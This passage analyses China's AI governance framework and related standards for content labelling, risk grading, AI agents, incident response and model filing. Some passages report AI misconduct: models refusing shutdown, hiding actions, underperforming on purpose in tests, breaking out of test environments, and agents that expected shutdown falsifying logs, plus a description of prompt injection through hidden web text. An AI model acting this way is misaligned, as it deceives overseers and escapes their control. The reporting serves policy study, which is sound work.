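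The State Council wrote of government "guidance" (引导), while TC260 wrote of government "regulation" (监管) in version 3.0, alongside industry self-discipline and public oversight. The difference may matter, since "guidance" is milder and suits a plan to promote adoption.

On 22 September 2025, TC260 also released practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI.

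The larger differences are in coverage. Version 2.0 covers weapons, loss of control, emotional dependence on chatbots, and AI's use of electricity, land and water, but item 14 does not. Item 14 also doesn't include stop switches or instructions for each stage of a system's life. However, item 14 is an instruction from the State Council to the ministries and provinces, and TC260 cannot give them orders.

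The State Council's AI+ opinions do not mention the Framework, although version 1.0 had been public for almost a year. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, presents the Framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international rules, and does not mention AI+. The official notice of version 3.0, republished by Xinhua, refers to the same initiative and omits AI+, as does TC260's preface.

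The missing reference to the AI+ opinions is notable because Chinese officials often name the policies they are implementing. For example, the opening paragraph of the official implementation opinions on AI agents, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, names the AI+ opinions as the policy they implement. TC260 had only three weeks to add a reference to version 2.0, but it had a year before version 3.0 and still did not put one in the preface.

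The timing also makes it unlikely that item 14 was the source of version 2.0. The drafters had to agree on nearly thirty risks among many institutions and publish the result in two languages, which would be hard to do in three weeks. They could have seen a draft of the AI+ opinions earlier, since the CAC and other bodies presumably commented on it. But nothing in the content requires this explanation, because much of the shared vocabulary is older than both documents:

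- The Global AI Governance Initiative already called for testing and assessment of risk levels, agile governance, and management by category and grade, as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology points out.
- Version 1.0 of the Framework, from September 2024, proposed tiered and category-based management of AI applications and a system for testing risk levels, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*.
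- Xi Jinping called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session in April 2025, four months before the AI+ opinions.

The two documents most likely resemble each other because both draw on the same stock of official phrases. A provincial official who has to "manage by category and grade" could still use the Framework, since it is the closest thing to instructions. But neither document directs officials to use it, and an official in another province could use a different scheme.

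### What changed in version 3.0

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 attributed the update mainly to the shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. It added that AI was making cyberattacks more automated and that risks were spreading from cyberspace into the physical world. Wen also considers agents the main difference from the earlier versions, because their actions online can now have direct effects offline.

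Agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical presence) each have their own list of application risks in the new version. For agents, there are four:

- Identity and permissions. An agent with more access than it needs may open restricted files or carry out sensitive operations.
- Reasoning and planning. It may misunderstand the user's intention, or an attacker may replace its goal.
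- Use of tools. A compromised plug-in may feed it false data.
- Memory. Stored information may be false, contaminated or stolen, and may affect decisions long afterwards.

The list for embodied AI covers faulty perception, physical accidents, harm in close contact with people, and failures that spread through groups of machines. TC260 counted emotional dependence on companion and care machines, and manipulation by them, as close-contact harms. Both lists cover products that the State Council promoted in the AI+ opinions.

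The Chinese half of the document runs to 48 pages, of which an appendix on managing agent risk takes up nine and the appendix on grading takes up three. TC260 evidently thought agents needed their own management method in addition to a place in the general grading scheme.

TC260 also gave more detail about how models misbehave. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, it cited industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done, or performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test. Some models, trying to improve their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real external systems. Version 2.0 had described loss of control largely as a possible result of a future leap in intelligence. A year later, TC260 listed such behaviour among the inherent risks of existing models, but kept a wider escape from human control among the derivative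 risks.

In the preface, TC260 warned that models were already showing signs of learning and optimising on their own and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It asked whether the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what humans can predict and control, and concluded that the matter needed "attention and vigilance". The warning is striking because TC260 sits under China's main AI regulator, but the response it called for is mild. In the principles, TC260 also called for studying agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. No chapter or section heading in the contents list is about self-improvement, and TC260 described promoting innovation as the "first priority".

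Regulatory sandboxes are meant to help reconcile innovation with safety by letting companies try out new products under limits and supervision, so that mistakes affect fewer people. TC260 gave sandboxes their own section and wrote that they should create room for tolerating and correcting errors. In the AI+ opinions, the State Council left open which faults officials should tolerate. Sandboxes partly settle this, since officials can tolerate faults that stay inside them. Officials would still have to decide who may enter and what result would end a trial.

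Version 3.0 sets out prohibited conduct, or "red lines", in downloading and using open-source models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a longer version of the conversation with Wen. In reply, Wen argued for a "dynamic balance", with stricter measures for high-risk innovations and looser ones for low-risk innovations. This approach has the same weakness as grading, because somebody has to recognise the risk before choosing the measures.

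### Diplomacy or a domestic roadmap?

Analysts disagree about the Framework's main audience. If TC260 writes mostly for foreign governments, the passages on weapons and loss of control may reflect the image China wants to project more than what Chinese companies will have to do. If it writes mostly for domestic readers, the same passages are a guide to future standards and rules.

There is a reasonable case that the framework serves diplomacy. According to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote the original to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. State media presented the next version similarly. The title of Lin's (2025) article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*,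 puts collaboration before risk. Each version has an official English translation, which Chinese companies don't need. In version 3.0, TC260 also called for a global governance framework with broad support and a leading role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. AI Safety in China's brief on that version mentioned the upcoming meeting between Xi and Donald Trump in its headline.

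Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The CAC released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China instead presented an initiative on international cooperation in AI+. Sheehan and Singer put even more weight on what followed version 1.0. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, which would have been unnecessary if the framework had been written for show. Some standards on labelling AI-generated content had since taken effect.

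Version 3.0 strengthens the case that the framework is aimed at a domestic audience. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that TC260 released it at the opening of the same annual event, held this time in Jinan. Its nine pages on managing agents are more useful to engineers in China than to diplomats abroad. Geopolitechs had also predicted in 2025 that the CAC would focus on its domestic system and let the new international organisation represent China abroad.

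The two purposes are compatible, and an English translation takes little effort. Hong, for example, reads version 2.0 both as support for China's AI industry and as a sign of willingness to cooperate, and compares its labelling measures with American and European practice. The domestic reading is stronger for grading, labelling and agents, where Chinese companies need practical instructions and TC260 has supplied some.

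It is weaker for catastrophic risks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a 2026 interview, the speaker says that AI safety has risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it, and gives version 2.0 as an example. That indecision would explain why the drafters included self-replicating AI and terrorist weapons in an official document but proposed little more than data filters and stop buttons.

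## How the Framework becomes standards and rules for AI agents

A company can ignore the Framework without penalty, so its effect depends on what TC260 and the regulators build from it. The next step is usually a technical standard, which gives engineers something specific to build or test. China has completed this step for labels on AI-generated content and has a draft standard for risk grading. Work on AI agents, for which the AI+ opinions set an adoption target, is at an earlier stage.

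### From a named risk to a standard

The table sets out the usual steps, with the labelling standard as the example.

| Step | What happens | AI content labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | TC260 lists the standards it thinks are needed | January 2025, after the draft had appeared |
| Call for drafters | TC260 invites companies, laboratories and institutes to help write the text | Before September 2024 |
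| Draft for comment | TC260 publishes a draft, and companies and others can object | September 2024 |
| Approval | The national standardisation authorities issue the final text | 28 February 2025 |
| Entry into force | Companies start to apply it, and must do so if it is mandatory | 1 September 2025 |

The last two dates come from the title page of the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025. The prefix "GB" alone marks a mandatory standard, "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and "GB/Z" marks guidance, which is weaker still.

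The standard sets out how to label content, and the CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) establish who has to do it. The regulator published the Measures on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on the same day as the standard. Together, the two documents call for explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which sit in a file's metadata. App stores must check the labelling materials of AI apps before listing the apps, and AI providers must submit labelling materials when they go through algorithm filing or a security assessment. A provider may supply a file without an explicit label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

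This still left engineers with questions about file formats. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes a practice guide of 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect. The guide turned a general worry about fake content into instructions a programmer could follow, specifying where to put the hidden label in JPEG, PNG, GIF and other image files.

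Labelling is an unusually favourable example, though. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the new rules implement labelling requirements from China's earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar content) and generative AI. The draft standard appeared in the same month as version 1.0 of the Framework, so the drafters must have started before the Framework was public. Labels are also easy to check, and the CAC already had a strong interest in controlling online information. TC260 has none of these advantages with loss of control, which has no earlier rules to build on and no agreed test.

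### The roadmap and the people behind it

The roadmap in the table is TC260's AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which TC260 released as a draft for comments. It lists 24 current and future standards for carrying out version 1.0 of the Framework. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), these include existing and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and planned standards on risk assessment, test benchmarks, agents and loss of control. For loss of control, TC260 proposed a guide to building safety guardrails, which are controls that block or limit what a model does. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide.

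MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024. In March 2025 the committee drafted a guide to standards it planned to finish within two to three years, on subjects including agents, risk classification and interpretability. These are industry standards, which rank below national ones. Still, two committees under different regulators were planning safety standards for agents at the same time, so a company could reasonably be unsure which to prepare for.

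Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 announced an AI Safety Working Group (WG9) on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies had handled most of the work. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT-CC, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre for security evaluation. Several of these bodies already test systems or respond to attacks, which should help them write checkable standards.

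On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

- Classifying and grading the security of AI applications.
- Assessing how mature an organisation's AI security capabilities are.
- The security of human-like interactive services, such as companion apps.
- Agent safety.
- Safety guardrails.
- Data security and personal information.

The list does not name loss of control, although work on agents and guardrails could cover part of it. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks "in advance", so at least the chair is interested. But TC260 had not yet updated its roadmap to match version 2.0 of the Framework, which was then more than six months old. Concordia AI has since joined WG9, so it can observe the group closely but may also be biased in its favor.

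### The standard for grading applications

The first item on that list comes most directly from the Framework. When TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025, it was already inviting experts to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC. It published the draft about ten months later, on 15 July 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*).

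According to public trackers, the standard has not been finalised. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* lists it as in consultation until 13 September 2027. China Briefing gives the same closing date and notes that 14 months is unusually long. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, a common length for these consultations. If the correct year is 2026, TC260 is probably revising the text now.

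Under the draft, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, its task and the system's intelligence. Tasks include content generation, decision support and autonomous control. The developer or operator then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assigns one of five levels. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition and ethics.

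The draft usefully replaces scale with task as one of the Framework's main grading factors. A diagnostic tool in one small hospital would therefore not look safer just because few people use it, although scale could still affect the estimate of severity. The task attribute also distinguishes a chatbot that explains a pension form from an agent that submits one. But likelihood is hard to estimate for a new product with no accident record.

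A grade has little effect until somebody attaches duties to it. TC260 has started on sector documents that could do so, and in July it called for drafters in finance, health care and broadcasting. On 18 July WG9 met in Shanghai to discuss national standards and rules for particular sectors. Drafts for six fields are due soon, according to the headline of Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). The drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft general guide to AI application security included organisations that will use the AI, among them two of the largest state banks and information centres under the health and education authorities. These organisations know how their own staff work, but they may also prefer requirements that are cheap to meet.

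### Emergency response

TC260's practice guide on AI security incidents, released a week after version 2.0 of the Framework, is mainly for companies that provide AI services. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- Content incidents, such as a model producing illegal information or teaching hacking techniques.
- Data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
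- Cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or knocking a service offline.

The severity of an incident depends on the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. The four levels, from lowest to highest, are "general", "significant", "major" and "especially major". A mass leak of sensitive personal data is a major incident, for example, while large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is especially major. These levels apply to incidents that have already happened, so they are separate from the Framework's five levels of risk.

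The guide sets out four stages for a company. The company first prepares a response team, drills and test libraries. It then monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. If an incident occurs, the company classifies it, suspends or retrains the system if necessary, and tells regulators. Afterwards it audits what happened and updates its plans. Most of this follows China's existing practice for cybersecurity incidents.

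The three types don't fit agents well. Suppose a company's purchasing agent misreads an instruction and pays the wrong supplier. It has produced no illegal content, nobody has stolen or altered any data, and there is no attacker. The company could still use the guide's procedures, but it would have to force the incident into a category. The guide also doesn't cover loss of control, and the only dangerous misuse it mentions, briefly, is AI-driven cyberattacks.

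The guide provides much of the monitoring, warning and emergency response that the State Council asked for in item 14, but only within a single company. The national response to agent risks was more improvised in early 2026, as the case of OpenClaw showed. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can install themselves, spread rapidly in China. On 5 February MIIT's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT-CC warned about malicious plug-ins, misread instructions and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own manual, and TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering use from installation to removal.

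WeChat users forwarded one People's Daily report on these warnings more than 100,000 times, according to Concordia AI. The warnings show that China has bodies that can spot a problem with an agent and publicise it. But the second warning came about six weeks after the first, and each agency seems to have acted on its own judgement.

The emergency guide and the agent guidelines of May 2026 do not add the national mechanisms missing from item 14, such as a threshold for public warnings or an authority that can order a response. In the agent guidelines, the regulators promised only to "explore" sharing information and warnings about the supply chain. Suspending a service also does not stop people from running downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

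### The agent guidelines of May 2026

Agents are a difficult case for this process because the 70% adoption target for 2027 covers them, but most of the standards for making them safe have not been written. An agent's mistakes are also harder to contain than a chatbot's, since an agent may send money or delete files before anyone reads its output.

To carry out the AI+ plan, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued implementation opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official cites the adoption target and says that agents' autonomy and high level of access have created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the three bodies named 19 typical uses for agents, from scientific research to social governance.

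The safety part of the guidelines is less strict than news reports have made it sound. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), says the guidelines "require" developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The text does list these four abilities, but in Sinocism's bilingual version they appear in a passage about research and development tools, and the sentence does not put a duty on any developer. They are better read as abilities that regulators want the industry to develop.

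In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the regulators call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. They also say that users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and have the final say over them, and that the agent should not exceed what the user authorised.

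For a travel assistant, this might mean comparing trains by itself, asking permission before buying a ticket, and never signing a visa declaration. The regulators did not sort actions in this way, so each company has to decide for itself until a standard does. The user's final say is also hard to put into practice. If the assistant asks before every step, people will stop reading the requests, and if it asks only once, for permission to "arrange the trip", the user gives up most of their control. A right to overrule the agent afterwards is useful for a calendar entry but not for an irreversible payment.

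The regulators also divided agents by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where agents may work, and to use filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves and report information, with platforms and industry bodies keeping order. This is sensible if the regulators classify agents well. An office agent with access to a hospital's email could do considerable damage, but it is unclear which category it would fall into.

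Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts find stories of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Events since May have weakened this argument. The Reuters story mentions two incidents: an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July, which the AI platform Hugging Face investigated, and one in August in which a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a British government institute's test environment. Limits on access are still a good idea, but these cases suggest that developers can't assume the limits will hold.

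### From TC260's report to a mandatory standard

TC260 had meanwhile published a 90-page report on agent safety. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with countermeasures for each. Most are practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The agent appendix of version 3.0 of the Framework came out some months later and covers similar topics.

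The more consequential part of the report is probably its proposal for eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first of these six is a basic security framework for agents, and the others include standards for testing, secure connections between agents, cooperation among agents, and classification of agent applications. If TC260 keeps to this timetable, some of the standards will arrive after the deadline for the 2027 adoption target.

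Standards for connecting agents arrived sooner. In June 2026 the authorities published seven, covering overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use (Zhao, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). They should cut development costs and help products reach the market faster. They also have some safety value, because investigators can trace an action more easily if every agent has a verified identity. But they are GB/Z documents, so they only offer guidance. At a conference in July, Han Xia of an MIIT advisory committee said that the safety governance of connected agents still needed improvement, according to Yicai.

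The most important step came later that month, when the national standardisation authority approved a project for a mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). According to a trade newspaper report carried by Xinhua, the CAC's party counterpart will oversee the project, and China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT-CC will lead the drafting. The standard is meant to turn general red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. It will focus on agents offered to the public, so a factory's internal agent would probably fall outside it.

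China Mobile's own researchers have shown how difficult it may be to draft standards for agents. With colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, they gave ten leading models tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, according to Concordia AI's summary, and agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates do not predict everyday behaviour. However, the falsified logs suggest that a standard should require logs the agent cannot edit.

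### Which documents bind a company

Only the labelling rules in this table bind companies today.

| Document | Status | Legal force for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures and standard | In force since September 2025 | Binding |
| Application-grading standard | Draft of July 2026 | None yet, and probably a recommended standard later |
| Emergency response guide | Published September 2025 | None |
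| Agent guidelines of the CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Issued May 2026 | None directly, but officials are expected to act on them |
| TC260's agent report | Published spring 2026 | None |
| Agent connection standards | Published June 2026 | None, as technical guidance |
| Basic security requirements for agents | Project approved July 2026 | Binding once in force |
| Industry pact on agents | Launched November 2026 | A voluntary promise |

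The pact in the last row follows a suggestion in the May guidelines that industry write its own rules. Twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched it at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Science and Technology Daily. Signatories may well keep their promises, because the regulators who encouraged the pact also decide on their filings.

Recommended standards can also be enforced in practice without becoming mandatory. According to China Briefing, regulators often use them as a benchmark when judging whether a company has obeyed a law. The penalty then comes from the law, and for mishandling personal information it can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A rule can also cite a standard directly, or the CAC can use one to decide which services pass filing, as it does for generative AI.

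Procurement may work faster than either. China Briefing expects state-owned companies and regulated sectors to ask bidders to meet the grading standard before any law requires it. Its parent firm sells compliance advice, but the prediction fits the AI+ plan, in which the State Council asked for more government purchasing of AI. For example, a state hospital buying a diagnostic agent could demand a grading record from every bidder.

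## Model evaluation, security assessment and filing

A risk grade describes how much harm an application could do, but the behavior of the model inside it still has to be tested. The State Council asked for three kinds of assessment in the AI+ opinions. Only the security assessment in item 13 can currently keep a product off the market. It applies to public services and mostly tests the content a model generates.

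### Three kinds of assessment

| | Capability assessment (item 7) | Security assessment and filing (item 13) | Forward-looking assessment (item 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better models | Compliance with safety and content rules | Early warning of harm |
| Who does it | Developers and benchmark organisations | The provider tests, and the CAC or its local office decides | Nobody by law; research institutes and some developers in practice |
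| When | Between one version and the next | Before a public launch, with new in-house tests after major updates | Whenever somebody chooses |
| Consequence of a bad result | Lost customers | No filing, and so no lawful public service | None, unless somebody decides to act |

The same test result can show an improvement under item 7 and a risk under item 14. For example, a model that gets better at chemistry is a better product, but it may also be more useful to someone who wants to make poison. A developer who tracks only capability would record the improvement and miss the possible risk.

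Buyers can easily confuse the three. If a supplier tells a hospital that its model has "passed an assessment", the supplier could mean a high benchmark score, a CAC filing or a test for dangerous behaviour. The hospital would learn very little from a filing about whether the model can read a scan.

### How a company files

The filing system rests on the CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Zhu and Lü of the law firm JT&N explain the procedure in an August 2026 article carried by Sina. In outline, it works like this:

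1. The company checks whether it serves the public, and whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". This means that the service could influence what people think or get them to act together, and a chatbot open to everybody easily fits the description.
2. The company works out which route applies. If it trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers, it usually needs a filing. If its app simply connects to a model that another company has filed, it needs only a registration.
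3. The company tests the service and prepares its documents. A filing covers the model's origin, training data, safety measures and content controls. A registration is mainly about who runs the app, which model it uses and how the operator handles safety.
4. The company applies through its local cyberspace office. The local office handles registrations, while the CAC completes filings at national level.
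5. Once the service is online, the company displays the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on the product page.

Some companies must also follow older procedures. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion must file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment, according to the law firm Han Kun. Providers of deep synthesis services that can influence public opinion must also file their algorithms. A company with a popular video app and a built-in chatbot could therefore face several overlapping procedures.

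The line between filing and registration is unclear for companies that adapt a model. Writing prompts, arranging workflows or connecting the model to a collection of documents does not usually change its status. Substantial retraining may, but Zhu and Lü point out that no public rule sets how much retraining is enough to change it. They suggest looking at whether the company changed the model's weights, whether the model's abilities changed in substance, who controls it, and who is responsible for its output. Two companies that did similar work could reasonably reach different conclusions.

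### What the national standard tests

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is the main guide to the tests and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so companies that want a filing have a strong reason to follow it. CNCERT-CC, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it.

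The drafters listed 31 risks in five groups and set a minimum number of test questions for each. The totals in the last column follow from those minimums.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
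| Commercial violations | 5 | Breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 40 |

The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. It chooses the topics of at least 870 of the questions. Assessors run two tests of the model, each with at least 1,000 questions from the bank. People judge the answers in one test, and software judges them in the other. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

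Assessors use two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, to test which questions a model refuses to answer. They draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

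Ordinary users would see far fewer failures than the 90% pass mark suggests, because many of the test questions should be designed to draw out bad answers. A bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all the questions together. If a provider has exactly 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 40 on accuracy and usefulness in specialised services, a model could get all 40 wrong and still score 98% by getting the rest right. The provider also prepares its own questions, and the drafters set minimum numbers and topics but no level of difficulty.

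None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to hack computers, its knowledge of weapons or loss of control. An answer explaining how to make a nerve agent would probably fail as illegal content or as a danger to health, but nobody has to ask the model for such instructions or measure its knowledge of nerve agents.

The standard also covers training data and system security. Providers should reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more training items must pass a manual check. Providers must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor for attacks and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. Assessors check much of this by reading policies, logs and training records, which can show that a company has a procedure but are weaker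 evidence that the procedure works.

CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, since Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. For example, companies must repeat in-house tests after each important update, but a company that updates its model every few weeks has to decide which updates are important and has an incentive to choose few of them.

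### Faster, narrower or stricter?

Since the State Council asked officials in item 13 to "optimise" the system, the most visible change has been that filing is more convenient. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the separate systems for algorithms and blockchain. It said it wanted to make filing more standardised and help companies and the public submit and look up information online.

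This should save time on forms, but it doesn't show that officials now decide more quickly. The number of approvals is also little evidence of faster decisions. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table shows how the totals grew.

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
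|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 generative AI filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) shows a slow start to the year, and filings were still below the 2025 average in March and April, when Digital Policy Alert counted 72. They rose to 120 in May and June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In July and August, registrations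 exceeded filings for the first time that year, according to figures in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The increase in approvals could be due to faster processing or more applications. The CAC's notices give the number of completed procedures but not waiting times or refusals, so they do not show which. The new online system could not have caused the increase, because it opened after the last period in the table.

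Registrations, the procedure for apps that connect to an already filed model, rose from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October. Stricter enforcement probably explains part of the increase, although the number of AI apps was presumably growing anyway. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misconduct in AI applications, with missing filings and registrations among its first priorities. Zhu and Lü describe an unnamed company that connected its app to a filed model and assumed that it needed no procedure of its own. Local inspectors disagreed and told the company to correct this.

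There is no sign that the filing system has narrowed. The CAC's latest notices list services that run on the phone itself as a separate group, with seven filings in July and August and three in September and October. The autumn filings also included one human-like interactive service, the category for companion apps. Separate measures on such services took effect in July, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

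On-device models are harder to supervise because they can work offline. The national standard therefore calls for a security module on the device that checks output against keywords, keeps logs and downloads updates when the device goes online. Filing also seems to depend on the product as well as the model. In November 2026, Yicai reported in a headline that Apple's generative AI service had completed filing for two more settings, tablets and laptops.

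On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security described filing as an entry procedure and "not proof of safety", according to Yicai. The bureau warned that companies building on a filed base model still need their own registration and security assessment if they serve the public. It also complained about companies that buy security equipment and never use it, or write rules that nobody follows. If a company cannot show that it carried out a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of mismanagement. These warnings are a sensible correction to an assessment that relies heavily on documents.

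Filing has become more convenient and harder to avoid, but there is little evidence that the tests have become easier or harder. The standardisation authorities issued the national standard in April 2025, four months before the AI+ opinions, so its pass marks cannot be a result of item 13.

### Tests that the law does not require

Several organisations test Chinese models for problems that filing misses. The table compares these tests with the security assessment.

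| Test | What it mainly measures | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment for filing | Content | Yes, for the public services that the rules cover |
| CAICT's hallucination test, 2025 | Reliability | No |
| CAICT's test of coding models, July 2025 | Security of models that write code | No |
| CAICT's assessments, 2026 | Security and reliability of models, platforms and devices | No, companies sign up |
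| Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Dangerous capability and loss of control | No, Concordia AI tests independently |

China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped to draft the national standard, discussed this. Oversight of the most advanced models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

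CAICT, a research institute with ties to MIIT, runs the most regular tests. Its April 2024 safety benchmark was fairly broad and included questions on whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. All fifteen models hallucinated in more than 10% of cases, and their rates varied widely. These rates depend on the questions asked, so they may differ in everyday use, but the results are still a poor basis for letting a model give medical advice without supervision.

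Ding first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, then corrected himself after finding CAICT's July 2025 tests of coding models. These covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Coding security covers both whether a model writes insecure code by mistake, which makes it unreliable, and whether it writes malware on request, which makes it dangerous. A single risk level does not separate these problems. CAICT also left most of its reported results anonymous, which makes it easier for companies to take part but does not help buyers avoid the high-risk models.

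Two further CAICT findings show how quickly tests can fall behind the technology. DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which a test of only the final answer would miss. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to trick it. In January 2026, CAICT wrote that AI safety testing was becoming more difficult.

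For its 2026 assessments, CAICT invited companies to register their products, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The tests fall into five categories:

- Models, including the security of those that write code.
- Platforms for developing large models.
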